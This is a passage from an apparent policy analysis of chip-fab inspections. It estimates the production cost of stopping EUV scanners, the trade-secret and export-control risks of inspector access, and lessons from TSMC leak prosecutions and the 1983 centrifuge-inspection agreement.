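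The expected cost of stopping a scanner depends on its availability if inspectors choose it without knowing whether it is working. The industry standard for measuring availability, SEMI E10, sorts a tool's time into categories such as scheduled and unscheduled downtime (Tallo, *Data-driven continuous improvement in the sub-fab is critical for HVM EUV lithography*). Public figures for EUV scanners are several years old. *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* (Cutress, 2019) gave ASML's average as about 75 percent, or 85 percent for customers who accepted fewer updates. *Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Chen, 2023) cites reports of more than 90 percent. At 90 percent, a randomly chosen scanner would have a one-in-ten chance of already being down, and the expected loss of revenue from a one-hour stop would fall from $220,000 to $198,000.

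### Do scanners really run at their rated speed?

Two checks suggest that the updated example is an upper estimate. At 220 exposures an hour, the 20 EUV scanners in the example fab could make 158,400 wafers in a 30-day month. That is almost as much as TechNode's figure for TSMC's entire 3-nanometre capacity, and TSMC has far more than 20 EUV scanners. TSMC uses some of its scanners for other processes, but the comparison suggests that real scanners make fewer exposures, real wafers need more exposures, or both.

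Chen's analysis supports the same conclusion. He divided ASML's totals for wafers exposed on all its EUV scanners by the number of scanners in use. For late 2022 he found about 904 exposures per scanner per day, or fewer than 40 an hour, compared with rated speeds of 120 to 180 an hour. At 38 exposures an hour, 20 exposures per wafer and $20,000 per wafer, an average hour of a scanner's time would be worth $38,000 in revenue, about a sixth of the updated figure.

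Chen considers several explanations, and the cost of an inspection depends on which is right. If the scanners worked quickly but stood idle more than 60 percent of the time, they were not bottlenecks and a short stop would have cost very little. If they were busy but slow, perhaps because the process needed a larger dose of light on each wafer, a lost hour would cost close to $38,000. Chen also suspects that many exposures were for research and development. His data predate the current shortage of AI chips, and scanners may be busier now. An operator could use its own logs to determine which explanation is right.

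### Why a stop elsewhere mostly causes delay

The formula applies in full only to the bottleneck. To find it, an operator calculates how many finished wafers an hour each type of tool could support. In the updated example, the EUV scanners could support 20 × 220 / 20 = 220 wafers an hour. If the fab's 60 DUV scanners each make 250 exposures an hour and a wafer needs 60 DUV exposures, the DUV scanners could support 60 × 250 / 60 = 250 wafers an hour, so the EUV scanners are the bottleneck.

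If inspectors stopped one DUV scanner, the other 59 could still support 246 wafers an hour, and the fab would lose no output. The operator could stop seven at once before DUV became the bottleneck. At a fab without EUV, like SMIC's, stopping a DUV scanner is more likely to reduce output.

This assumes that any DUV scanner can take over another's work. In practice an operator may reserve a scanner for particular layers, because each machine distorts the pattern slightly and layers line up best when the same machine prints them. Wafers for those layers would then have to wait. A simple flow model shows for how long. Let the tool have a capacity of c wafers an hour and a utilization of u, so that wafers arrive at a steady rate of u × c. During a stop of T hours the queue grows to T × u × c wafers. After the restart, the tool processes c wafers an hour while u × c new ones arrive, so the queue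 shrinks by (1 − u) × c an hour. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

recovery time = T × u / (1 − u)

For a two-hour stop, this gives:

- 8 hours at 80 percent utilization
- 18 hours at 90 percent
- 38 hours at 95 percent

No wafer waits for the full 38-hour recovery. The wafer that arrives just as the tool stops waits two hours, and later arrivals wait less and less until the queue has gone. These wafers are delayed by an average of one hour, in a process that takes about three months. In a real factory, wafers arrive unevenly and other tools break down, so recovery would usually take longer than in the model.

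A stop at another tool can still reduce output if the bottleneck runs out of wafers. Operators keep a queue in front of the bottleneck to prevent this. If four hours of work are waiting at the EUV scanners, a two-hour stop upstream will not leave them idle, but a six-hour stop might.

The model also helps estimate the unrecovered share in the main formula. As utilization approaches 100 percent, the recovery time grows without limit, and a tool that never catches up loses that output permanently. A bottleneck running at 95 percent has enough slack to recover from a one-hour stop in 19 hours, and if nothing else went wrong in that time, the fab would lose no output. The operator would lose the full $176,000 of contribution margin only if its bottleneck had no slack and its customers would not wait.

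### When a delay ruins wafers

Some process steps must follow one another within a fixed time. A freshly cleaned silicon surface grows a thin layer of oxide in air, so the next tool may have to deposit a film on it within a few hours. Photoresist changes chemically after exposure, so the wafer has to be baked before the pattern degrades. If a wafer waits too long, staff may be able to clean it and repeat the step, but otherwise they scrap it.

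Chipmakers treat these limits as part of the recipe and rarely publish them, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose wafers must reach a deposition tool within six hours of cleaning and normally wait three. A two-hour stop extends the longest wait to five hours, and every wafer still meets the limit, but a four-hour stop extends it to seven, and wafers cleaned shortly before the stop miss the limit. Wafers not yet cleaned are safe because the operator can hold them back until the tool restarts.

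Warning therefore reduces the damage. If the operator knows six hours ahead that a tool will stop, it can avoid starting any wafer that would get stuck. An inspector who arrives unannounced could achieve nearly the same result by letting staff choose when to stop the tool within the next few hours. The inspector could watch the tool in the meantime, so the operator would have little opportunity to alter it.

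The value of a scrapped wafer depends on how far it has progressed. A wafer ruined halfway through has used 10 of its 20 EUV exposures, so replacing it takes half the bottleneck capacity of a finished wafer, plus materials. A wafer ruined near the end costs almost its full price. One carrier of 25 nearly finished wafers is worth 25 × $20,000 = $500,000, more than the revenue from two hours of a bottleneck scanner. An inspection that stopped a tool for ten minutes while it was processing wafers could therefore cost more than one that stopped it for an hour after the last wafer had left.

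### How long a restart takes

Getting a tool ready again often accounts for much of the production time lost to a stop. To requalify a scanner, staff would typically expose test wafers and measure whether the pattern is in focus, is the right size, and lines up with the layer below. They would also check for new particles. A scanner that sat idle with its doors closed may need only a brief check or none. If staff have opened an EUV scanner, it needs much more work, because pumps have to restore its vacuum and people and parts may have brought in contamination.

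Edwards, which sells a service meant to prevent unplanned stops, describes a fab where failures in vacuum and exhaust-treatment equipment stopped production tools unexpectedly. An unplanned stop took 18 hours of maintenance, compared with 11.5 hours for a planned one. The fab estimated that cleaning, recovery and requalification after unexpected stops took at least 500 extra hours a year across 75 tools. These figures are not specific to scanners, but an inspection that stops a tool without notice can likewise cost more than a planned one, even when staff do similar work, because the parts and people are not ready.

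Cutress reports that replacing a defective mirror in an EUV scanner used to stop the machine for 48 hours, and that ASML designed the NXE:3400C to cut this to 8 to 10 hours. These figures are for repairs in 2019. An inspector who only looked inside might need less time but would still have to wait while staff opened, closed and tested the machine, so 10 hours is a reasonable working assumption for an inspection that opens an EUV scanner.

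Requalification would directly cost $7,000 if it took two engineers 10 hours each at $100 an hour and used 25 blank wafers at $200 each. This is less than a tenth of the estimated loss from one hour of stopped production.

### Four ways to inspect a scanner

The table uses the updated inputs to compare four ways of inspecting one EUV scanner. It assumes that the scanner is a bottleneck running at its rated speed, that the fab recovers half the lost output, and that no wafers are scrapped.

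| Type of inspection | Added time out of production | Finished wafers lost | Revenue lost | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking without stopping the scanner | None | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pausing between batches | 15 minutes | 2.75 | $55,000 | $22,000 |
| Visiting during planned maintenance | None, if the restart is on time | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Opening the scanner specially | 10 hours | 110 | $2.2 million | $880,000, plus about $7,000 for requalification |

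**Looking without stopping** is enough for counting scanners and checking external seals, and costs the operator only its escorts' time.

**Pausing between batches** would suit short tasks on the outside of the machine, such as fitting a sensor where carriers dock or reading the software version from a control screen. At 220 wafers an hour, a scanner finishes a carrier of 25 in about seven minutes, so inspectors would not wait long for a break, and the scanner could be empty when it pauses. The estimate of $22,000 assumes that the machine restarts without requalification. If staff had to run tests for an hour afterward, the cost would rise to $110,000.

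**Visiting during planned maintenance** lets inspectors see inside a machine that staff have already opened. The visit costs nothing extra if they finish before the maintenance ends, but each hour they delay the restart costs $88,000, the same as any other hour lost at a bottleneck tool. Maintenance that takes 11.5 hours, as at the fab Edwards describes, should leave time to look inside. But the operator sets the schedule, so it could reverse an alteration before the inspectors arrive.

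Inspectors arriving at random times could partly avoid this problem by examining whichever scanners were already down. At 90 percent availability, an average of two of the example fab's 20 EUV scanners are down at any time. If the stops are independent, the chance that at least one is down is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent. Not every stop involves opening the machine, so the chance of finding one open would be lower. An operator could also avoid opening a scanner it wanted to hide, but only until that scanner needed maintenance.

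**Opening a scanner just for an inspection** would stop it for about 10 hours and cost an estimated $880,000, 40 times as much as a 15-minute pause. If the stop lasted 48 hours, as mirror replacements did on older machines, the estimated loss would be about $4.2 million. Inspectors would have to suspect something serious to justify this, and they could first seal the scanner and wait for its next maintenance. At the speeds Chen calculated, the loss from a 10-hour stop would be closer to $150,000.

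### Losses from real stoppages

Companies publish losses from accidents and natural disasters, but seldom from the failure of a single tool. One of the best-documented cases is Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas. A winter storm cut power and water in the region in February 2021. The plant shut down on 16 February and returned to normal operations on 1 April (Fierce Electronics, *Samsung reports 15% semi profit drop, warns on smartphones*). A Samsung vice president put the damage at 300 to 400 billion won, with about 71,000 wafers affected (quoted in Kim 2021, *The Korea Times*). At the exchange rate Kim uses, that is $270 million to $360 million, or roughly $3,800 to $5,100 per wafer. The plant made older types of chips that sell for much less than those in the examples above.

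TSMC (2025) announced that it had to scrap a number of wafers after a magnitude 6.4 earthquake on 21 January 2025, although its buildings had no structural damage and power and water were working normally. It estimated the loss after insurance at NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million at the time). TSMC's annual report for 2024 also records a loss of about NT$3 billion from earthquakes in the second quarter of that year.

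TSMC's announcement does not give the number of wafers scrapped. TechPowerUp's *Around 20,000 TSMC Wafers Reported Damaged by Earthquake* (2025) relayed an unconfirmed estimate of 10,000 to 20,000. That estimate implies a loss of $8,000 to $16,000 per wafer, though the total may include damage other than scrapped wafers. Production resumed fairly quickly, so ruined wafers probably accounted for more of the loss than idle hours.

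After the earthquake, TSMC moved its quarterly revenue forecast towards the lower end of a range from $25 billion to $25.8 billion, but left its full-year outlook unchanged and said it was working to recover the lost production. The unchanged outlook suggests that even a busy chipmaker expected to recover much of what it had lost, which supports using an unrecovered share below one. However, a full-year outlook is too approximate to show that TSMC made up every wafer.

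Neither case is a good guide to the cost of an inspection. Dividing Samsung's loss by the hours between the shutdown and the end of March gives about $260,000 to $350,000 an hour. That is close to the $220,000 of revenue in the updated example, but only by coincidence. Samsung's figure is for a whole site making cheaper chips, averaged over weeks while production gradually returned, and the example is for one scanner at full speed.

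A sudden power cut or earthquake also does different damage from a planned inspection. It stops hundreds of tools mid-batch, with wafers still inside, and wafers waiting between steps pass their time limits all along the line. Afterward the same engineers have to requalify every tool, so most tools wait their turn. When inspectors stop one scanner at a convenient moment, it can be empty, the other tools keep running, and engineers are free to restart the scanner.

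Dividing a site's loss by its number of tools would spread the loss evenly over tools that differ greatly in importance, and would include scrap that a planned stop can avoid. The fab's maintenance records would be a much better guide. An operator that sorts its downtime into the SEMI E10 categories already knows how long each scanner was out of production after past interruptions. Inspectors and operators could use a year of those records to agree on a standard number of hours for each type of stop before the first visit. They would still have to agree on what an hour is worth, which would require the operator to disclose its exposures per wafer, its margins and how busy it is, or to accept a conventional figure instead.

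## What an inspector could learn about a manufacturing process

Even if an operator never disclosed its exposures per wafer or how busy it is, inspectors could work out some of this during their visits. The harm to the operator depends on whether the information is still secret, who receives it, and how soon it goes out of date.

### What counts as a trade secret

Most countries share a legal definition, which comes from the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS. Taiwan's intellectual property office reprints the relevant article in 經濟部智慧財產局's *與貿易有關之智慧財產權協定第39條(TRIPS §39)*. Under Article 39, a company can protect information that meets three conditions:

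- It is secret, meaning that people who normally deal with this kind of information do not generally know it and cannot easily get it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- The company has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

An etching recipe would normally meet all three. The fact that a leading fab owns EUV scanners would fail the first, because the whole industry knows it. Many other facts about a fab are less clear-cut. Article 39 also protects specific combinations of known information, so a complete list of one fab's tools could be a secret even if every tool on it appears in a sales catalogue.

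Business information can also qualify as a trade secret. In April 2026, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court accepted that TSMC had shown enough to protect internal documents about its technology, processes, sales or operations during a lawsuit (智慧財產及商業法院, 2026). In a separate case, the court restricted the use of documents that TSMC said covered the materials and thickness of protective layers, the composition of cleaning solutions, and quality indicators for each fab (智慧財產及商業法院, *刑事裁定 114年度刑營秘聲字第6號*). These rulings only limited what lawyers could do with the documents, so the court did not have to examine each claim as closely as it would at trial.

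TRIPS lets companies stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing their secrets by dishonest means, such as breach of contract or breach of confidence. An inspector would not break this rule by seeing a recipe on an authorised visit, but would break it by later passing the recipe to a rival in breach of a duty of confidentiality. Without such a duty, the operator would have a weaker case, and a court might even decide that the operator had not taken reasonable steps to protect the recipe. Article 39 also requires governments to protect certain test data that companies submit to them, but only for new medicines and farm chemicals, so an inspection agreement would need its own rule for data from fabs.

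### How the secrets could leak

The table sorts a fab's secrets by how an inspector might come across them. Its time periods are rough judgments based on how quickly the technology changes. TSMC began mass production of 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán impone penas de hasta 10 años de cárcel* (2026), about three years after it began mass production of 3-nanometre chips. A chipmaker several generations behind could use an old secret for much longer than TSMC's closest rivals could.

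| How the secret could leak | Who would gain | How long it stays valuable | Which inspection task needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor layout and tool mix, seen by eye | Rival chipmakers, equipment makers, foreign governments | 2 to 5 years, until the operator re-equips the line | Counting scanners, though only the scanners matter |
| Recipes and alarms on screens | Rival chipmakers, equipment makers | 3 to 6 years | None |
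| Dose, focus and yield in tool logs and test data | Rival chipmakers; customers negotiating a price | Years for dose and focus, months for yield | None; checking output needs only wafer counts |
| Chip designs on reticles | Competitors of the chip's designer; anyone who wants to copy or tamper with the chip | Mainly until the chip goes on sale | Checking what chips the fab makes |
| Materials in samples | Rival chipmakers, materials suppliers | Until sale for what remains in the chip; years for materials used only during production | Checking what chips the fab makes |
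| Production volumes and customers, inferred from repeated counts | Investors, customers, rival chipmakers | Weeks or months, until companies publish their results | Checking output |

Recipes are among the most valuable secrets in the table, but no inspection task requires seeing them. The task that comes closest is confirming that nobody has altered a scanner, because inspectors might want to read the software version from a control screen. They would also see any recipe or alarm on that screen, and an alarm can reveal which step is giving the operator trouble.

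How much an inspector could take away depends on whether they can record what they see. A recipe with 20 steps and 30 settings for each step contains 600 numbers. Few people could memorise that many during a 10-minute stop at a machine, but any inspector with a camera could photograph them.

A visitor to the factory floor can remember one surprising fact without a camera. A rival would learn something about the operator's plans by seeing one of ASML's newest scanners in a development area. An equipment maker would learn from nameplates which competitors had won the orders for a group of tools. A foreign government might be more interested in whether a fab had obtained machines that export controls were supposed to keep from it. The operator might hide that information more carefully than any recipe, even though it would not be a trade secret in the usual sense.

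An inspector could learn little from looking at a reticle with the naked eye. Scanners typically shrink its pattern to a quarter of the size, so lines 36 nanometres wide on the wafer are 144 nanometres wide on the reticle, which is still too small to see. The inspector may learn more from the label, which can identify the customer. Someone with a microscope could see one layer of the design on a single reticle and reconstruct much of the design from a full set.

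A sample of a finished chip reveals little that is secret once the chip is on sale, because anyone can buy one, cut it open and study its layers. A half-finished wafer reveals more about the process, because it may still carry photoresist and temporary films that later steps remove. It also shows inspectors less of the chip's design, so it is a poor sample for both them and the operator.

### Separating a wafer count from a recipe

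Tools in a modern fab report to the factory's computers through standard interfaces published by SEMI, an industry association. SEMI's *EUVL* includes an account of these interfaces by Alan Weber of the software company Cimetrix. He describes one minute in a fab that has more than 5,000 pieces of equipment and starts 100,000 wafers a month.

| Standard | What it does | Examples from one minute in Weber's fab |
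|---|---|---|
| GEM (Generic Equipment Model) | Connects tools to the systems that schedule work, move carriers and manage recipes | 240 carriers processed, 300 recipes downloaded, 600 carriers moved |
| GEM300 | Adds detailed tracking for automated 300-millimetre fabs | 75,000 wafer movements inside tools, 360,000 changes of recipe step |
| EDA (Equipment Data Acquisition) | Collects large amounts of process data on demand | 10 gigabytes from lithography, 100 gigabytes from other areas |

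Weber's example shows that finishing a carrier and downloading a recipe are separate events, although its numbers are illustrative and do not all agree. Sending 100,000 wafers a month through his 1,500 steps would mean processing about 139 full carriers a minute, not 240. Under GEM, the factory's computer also chooses which data a tool sends with each event, so the operator could set up a report containing only the tool's identity, the number of wafers and the time.

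A complete log would reveal much more, including measurements that would help a rival. According to SEMI, ASML also uses scanner data on wafer focus, alignment and levelling, and these measurements help engineers correct the process.

Even a bare count can reveal part of a recipe if it includes exact times. Suppose a scanner processes a wafer every 16.4 seconds, or 220 an hour, and shines light on the wafer for 8 of those seconds. The other 8.4 seconds go on moving and measuring. If an inspector's sensor shows wafers leaving every 24.4 seconds on another layer, and nothing else has slowed the machine, then

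(24.4 − 8.4) / 8 = 2

The second layer needs twice the dose, the light energy that reaches each part of the wafer. Real timings are less regular, but averaging over thousands of wafers would remove much of the noise. A daily total for the scanner would combine many layers and idle time, so an inspector could learn almost nothing about the dose from it.

The operator controls the computer that produces a filtered report, so an operator exceeding a production cap could leave out some wafers. A separate sensor at the docking port would give inspectors their own count. The more inspectors rely on the operator's data, the more of it they may want to see to check that it is genuine. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by proposing neutral outside verifiers and ways of sharing data that preserve privacy.

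### What inspectors could infer from totals

Totals are safer than detailed logs, but several totals together can reveal a secret that none of them contains. Suppose that in one month the example fab uses 52,000 blank wafers, makes 1 million EUV exposures and ships 50,000 finished wafers. At their rated speed of 220 exposures an hour, the fab's 20 EUV scanners could make 3.17 million exposures in the month. Anyone with these figures could calculate:

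- 1,000,000 / 50,000 = 20 EUV exposures per finished wafer
- 50,000 / 52,000 = 96 percent of wafers surviving production
- 1,000,000 / 3,170,000 = 32 percent of the scanners' rated capacity in use

One month's results would be approximate because they would include test wafers and repeated exposures, and because most wafers shipped in June would have been started in March. With monthly inspections, an inspector could correct for the delay and see trends. A fall in the number of blank wafers would suggest weakening orders about three months before finished shipments fell, and an investor could trade on that.

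If inspectors also sampled chips to see what the fab was making, they could estimate how much of the output went to each customer. For a company that designs AI chips but has no fab of its own, the estimate would come close to a sales forecast. A fab operator might therefore accept a single count but object to a long series of them.

### Whose secrets they are

Some of the secrets in a fab belong to other companies. A contract manufacturer like TSMC holds its customers' chip designs, and every fab uses machines that contain their makers' secrets. In *民事裁定 114年度民秘聲字第3號*, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court granted the American equipment maker Lam Research protection for documents that included drawings of parts for deposition and etching chambers, circuit designs and test procedures. An inspector checking inside an open tool for tampering would see some of those parts.

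Even a photograph of the outside of a wafer carrier could cause a dispute. In 智慧財產及商業法院's *民事裁定 114年度民秘聲字第26號*, the Taiwanese supplier Gudeng Precision claimed that the appearance, components, materials and operating parameters of one of its carriers were secret, and the court restricted the use of the documents at issue. A fab has thousands of carriers, and a wide-angle camera watching a scanner would probably record some of them. The images might not show anything useful at that distance, but the operator would have to check whether its contract with the supplier allowed them.

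Equipment makers and customers may therefore have a legal right to object even if the operator welcomes inspectors. Their interests also conflict. An equipment maker might let inspectors count wafers but not look inside its machine, while a chip designer might prefer the reverse.

### When showing a tool to an inspector counts as an export

American law can treat a conversation or a factory tour as an export. Lawyers from Covington & Burling explained the rules in a briefing hosted by an industry group for makers of chip-design software (ESD Alliance, 2026). Controlled "technology" includes information necessary to develop, produce, operate or repair an item. A company in the United States that discloses such technology to someone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident makes a "deemed export", even if nothing leaves the country. The briefing lists facility tours with visual inspection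 among the ways this can happen.

The rules also apply to some technology outside the United States. If a fab in Taiwan showed an inspector from a third country the controlled repair instructions for an American etching tool, this could be a "deemed re-export". If an inspector learned controlled technology in Arizona, carrying notes on it abroad might also be an ordinary export.

Under American export regulations, a visual inspection counts as a release of technology only if it reveals controlled information. Whether the fab needs a licence depends on the technology and the inspector's nationality. Reading a scanner's serial number would probably not reveal controlled information, but seeing a recipe on a screen or the inside of an open tool might.

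ABC Color reports that Taiwan's National Security Act treats chip processes more advanced than 14 nanometres as key national technology. An employee who answered an inspector's question in too much detail might fear prosecution unless the government had authorised the disclosure. The states in an inspection agreement would need to settle this beforehand, or an operator could refuse access and truthfully cite the law. A fab with American tools might need more than its own government's permission.

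### What the TSMC prosecutions show

The best-documented recent leak from a leading fab began with Chen Li-ming, who had worked on production yield at TSMC before joining the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chip equipment manufacturer. According to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, prosecutors said he repeatedly asked TSMC employees for confidential technical information between 2023 and 2025 to help his new employer win orders.

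In August 2023, Chen met a former colleague, Wu Ping-chun, in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters, where Wu opened a file about the 2-nanometre process on his work laptop, according to a summary of the court's findings reported by Domino Theory, a news site that covers Taiwan. The leaks continued until June 2025. *台積電洩密案／台灣東京威力行銷主管湮滅證據 獲緩刑3年定讞* (聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's *United Daily News*) describes engineers opening files for Chen to photograph, or taking the photographs themselves, in places that included a restaurant and two of the engineers' homes. One engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no right to use the database he copied from and logged in with a colleague's password without the colleague knowing what he was doing, according to *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (香港中通社, a Hong Kong news agency, 2026).

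The case is now closed. Focus Taiwan reports that on 30 July 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh, who will serve 10 and 6 years. Wu and another engineer, Ko Yi-ping, did not appeal their sentences of 3 and 2 years. In April 2026, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court had given Tokyo Electron's subsidiary a suspended fine of NT$150 million for failing to supervise Chen Li-ming, on condition that it paid NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. 聯合新聞網 reports that the Supreme Court has since upheld the suspended 10-month sentence of the last defendant, a Tokyo Electron employee who had deleted evidence.

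Focus Taiwan describes the second leaked process as 14-nanometre, while 聯合新聞網 gives 14 angstroms, or 1.4 nanometres. The smaller figure is more plausible because prosecutors treated the material as key national technology, and the law covers only processes more advanced than 14 nanometres.

Over 22 months, the people behind these leaks copied detailed records. They knew which files mattered and could open them, using someone else's password if necessary. An inspector who spends 10 minutes at each scanner, escorted by an employee and without a phone, has far less opportunity to do the same.

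However, the first meeting does resemble part of an inspection, since inspectors also sit in meeting rooms and look at records. An outsider sat in a room at TSMC while an employee showed him a screen, and neither had to enter the cleanroom. A corrupt inspector would still need a cooperative employee or a chance to photograph something, but an inspector who returned every month for years could get to know the staff the way Chen knew his old colleagues.

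The evidence in the case also shows how an operator can trace a leak. In *刑事裁定 114年度刑國營訴字第1號* (2026), a ruling on the detention of two defendants, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (智慧財產及商業法院) cites confidentiality agreements, TSMC's records of employee accounts, its monitoring logs and images of photographed screens. An inspector who never logs in to TSMC's systems would leave fewer traces.

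Other prosecutions have also involved insiders. Taiwanese prosecutors have accused a former TSMC deputy manager of copying 21 confidential documents (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). In South Korea, a former Samsung manager received a final sentence of six years and four months (세계일보, *‘반도체 기술 중국 유출’ 전 삼성전자 부장 재상고 기각*). He had founded an equipment company in China and secretly sent design data for Samsung's deposition tools to a separate server. Court cases cannot show how risky treaty inspectors would be, because no fab has let any in, and they include only leaks that someone discovered.

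The threat to trade secrets is not limited to one country. The Taiwanese legal scholar 章 (2026) points out in *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* that Taiwan wrote its laws with China in mind, yet the two most prominent TSMC cases of 2025 involved a Japanese partner and an American competitor. An operator would therefore still have reason to worry even if inspectors from hostile states were excluded.

### Putting a price on exposure

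In principle, an operator could price the risk by multiplying the chance of a leak by the loss it would cause:

expected loss = chance that inspections leak a secret × loss if they do

An estimate covering several secrets would add up the results for each one. A guide to trade secrets from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, also treats valuing a company's secrets and identifying the risks to them as separate steps. For fab inspections, figures for both the value and the risk are little better than guesses.

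If each visit has the same independent chance p of causing a serious leak, the chance of at least one leak in n visits is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Monthly inspections over ten years add up to 120 visits. The chance of at least one serious leak in that time is about 1.2 percent if p is 0.01 percent, 11 percent if p is 0.1 percent, and 70 percent if p is 1 percent. There is no record of fab inspections that would show which of these values is most realistic.

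The assumption that each visit carries an independent risk is also doubtful. If a spy agency recruited one regular inspector, every visit by that person would be dangerous, while visits by honest colleagues might carry almost no risk. The operator would then care more about who the inspectors were than about how often they came.

The loss is no easier to estimate, and the available figures measure different things. Tokyo Electron's subsidiary agreed to pay TSMC NT$100 million, or about $3.1 million, but that sum may reflect the companies' relationship more than the value of the secrets, since they depend on each other and had reasons to settle. About seven months after the verdict, TSMC gave Tokyo Electron a supplier award, according to People News' *台積電供應商大洗牌 和碩、矽品、漢唐新入榜*. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometre technology had reached third parties, though investigators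 found TSMC material in its subsidiary's cloud storage.

In the Samsung case, investigators put the cost of developing the leaked technology at 73.6 billion won, or about $51 million at an assumed rate of 1,450 won to the dollar. Samsung still has the technology, so its loss depends on what competitors do with their copy, and could be much smaller or much larger than the development cost.

The operator could instead estimate the sales it would lose. Suppose a process earns $24 billion a year, from 100,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each. A leak lets a rival catch up six months sooner and take 5 percent of the orders during that time. With a contribution margin of 80 percent, the loss is

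$24 billion × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.8 = $480 million

The table combines these three losses with the three probabilities.

| Chance of a leak over ten years | Loss of $3.1 million | Loss of $51 million | Loss of $480 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 percent | $37,000 | $610,000 | $5.7 million |
| 11 percent | $350,000 | $5.7 million | $54 million |
| 70 percent | $2.2 million | $36 million | $336 million |

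The highest result is about 9,000 times the lowest, and the public evidence doesn't rule out either. Even this range leaves out the possibility that the rival would have obtained the secret anyway, perhaps by hiring one of the operator's engineers, in which case the inspection would have caused little or none of the loss. The table could also understate the total loss, because it counts only the operator's losses and a leaked chip design would mainly hurt the operator's customer.

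## How centrifuge owners and inspectors agreed on access in 1983

In the 1970s, owners of uranium enrichment plants wanted to keep their centrifuges secret, but international inspectors could not be sure what the centrifuges were making without going inside. In 1983 the two sides agreed to give inspectors a limited right to enter at short notice. This agreement is probably the closest precedent for inspecting a chip factory.

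### How a centrifuge plant works

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only 0.711 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent. An enrichment plant raises this share using uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine that turns into a gas when warmed. The gas flows into a centrifuge, a tall machine with a fast-spinning rotor. Molecules containing uranium-238 are slightly heavier and crowd towards the rotor wall, so the gas nearer the centre holds a little more uranium-235. One pipe draws off the enriched gas and another the depleted gas.

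One centrifuge enriches a small flow of gas only slightly, so the operator connects many of them into a cascade. Each stage sends its enriched gas forward to the next stage and its depleted gas back to the previous one. The connected machines stand in the cascade hall. Staff attach cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, called feed, at stations outside the hall. At other stations they fill cylinders with the enriched product and the depleted remainder, called tails. Large pipes called headers collect the gas from the cascades.

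The industry measures a plant's capacity in separative work, the effort of splitting feed into product and tails:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

separative work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are their shares of uranium-235. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, use the example of a plant that turns natural uranium into 5 percent product and leaves tails at 0.34 percent. Each kilogram of product then needs 12.56 kilograms of feed and leaves 11.56 kilograms of tails:

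1 × 2.65 + 11.56 × 5.642 − 12.56 × 4.869 ≈ 6.7 units

A plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year, or a million separative work units, could make about 149 tonnes of 5 percent enriched uranium a year.

### What inspectors feared

Uranium counts as highly enriched once 20 percent of it is uranium-235, and as low-enriched below that. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" in time to respond. According to Boyer, Gordon and Jo, a significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms in low-enriched uranium. They describe three ways an operator could cheat.

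The most serious is to make highly enriched uranium, because it can go directly into a weapon. The same centrifuges can produce it if the operator rearranges the connections between them or passes the gas through repeatedly. By the formula above, a significant quantity at 90 percent enrichment takes about 5 tonnes of separative work, or half a percent of what a 1,000-tonne plant does in a year. An operator who starts with the plant's normal product needs even less. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010), in *Defining the Needs for Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards*, give an example in which bringing a batch to 5 percent takes 4,200 tonnes of separative work and reaching 90 percent takes only 1,200 more.

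Larger plants increase the danger. Goldston, Walker and Glaser, of Princeton University, consider a 4,000-tonne plant whose operator converts one 500-tonne unit. With ten days' stock of 5 percent uranium and continuing supplies from the other units, the plant could make 17 significant quantities of weapons-usable material a month.

An operator could also divert part of the declared product. The 1,000-tonne plant makes about 20 kilograms of uranium-235 a day in low-enriched form, so a significant quantity is less than four days' output. Finally, the operator could bring in undeclared feed, enrich it to the normal level and send the extra product to a secret plant for further enrichment.

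Entering the cascade hall helps inspectors detect some of these schemes more than others. In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered which steps of each scheme an inspector inside could detect. An inspector might catch cascades making highly enriched uranium. Cascades making too much low-enriched uranium would be operating normally, so the inspector could only hope to notice unexpected cylinders or altered equipment.

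### What a look inside could reveal

An inspector in the hall would see roughly how long and wide the machines were from their outer casings, and how the operator had connected them from the pipes, but would not see inside a rotor. Counting the machines could also reveal how well they performed. If a plant known to do 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year held 20,000 centrifuges (a number chosen for illustration), each would do 50 kilograms a year. A rival could compare that figure with the output of its own machines.

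These secrets also had military value. A. Q. Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment programme, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s on a project for Urenco, the British, West German and Dutch enrichment company. According to *Part 1* (2021) of an online archive's account of the affair, Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge and took documents home. He also had access to production facilities, where someone saw him carrying a writing pad. At the time he denied passing the documents to Pakistan.

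Khan was an insider with a security clearance, and the documents probably taught him far more than walking through a centrifuge hall would have. But the case gave governments a reason to worry about anyone who might take notes near the machines. An inspection meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons could contribute to it, so even governments that wanted strong inspections had reason to limit what inspectors saw.

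### From a refused entry to an agreement

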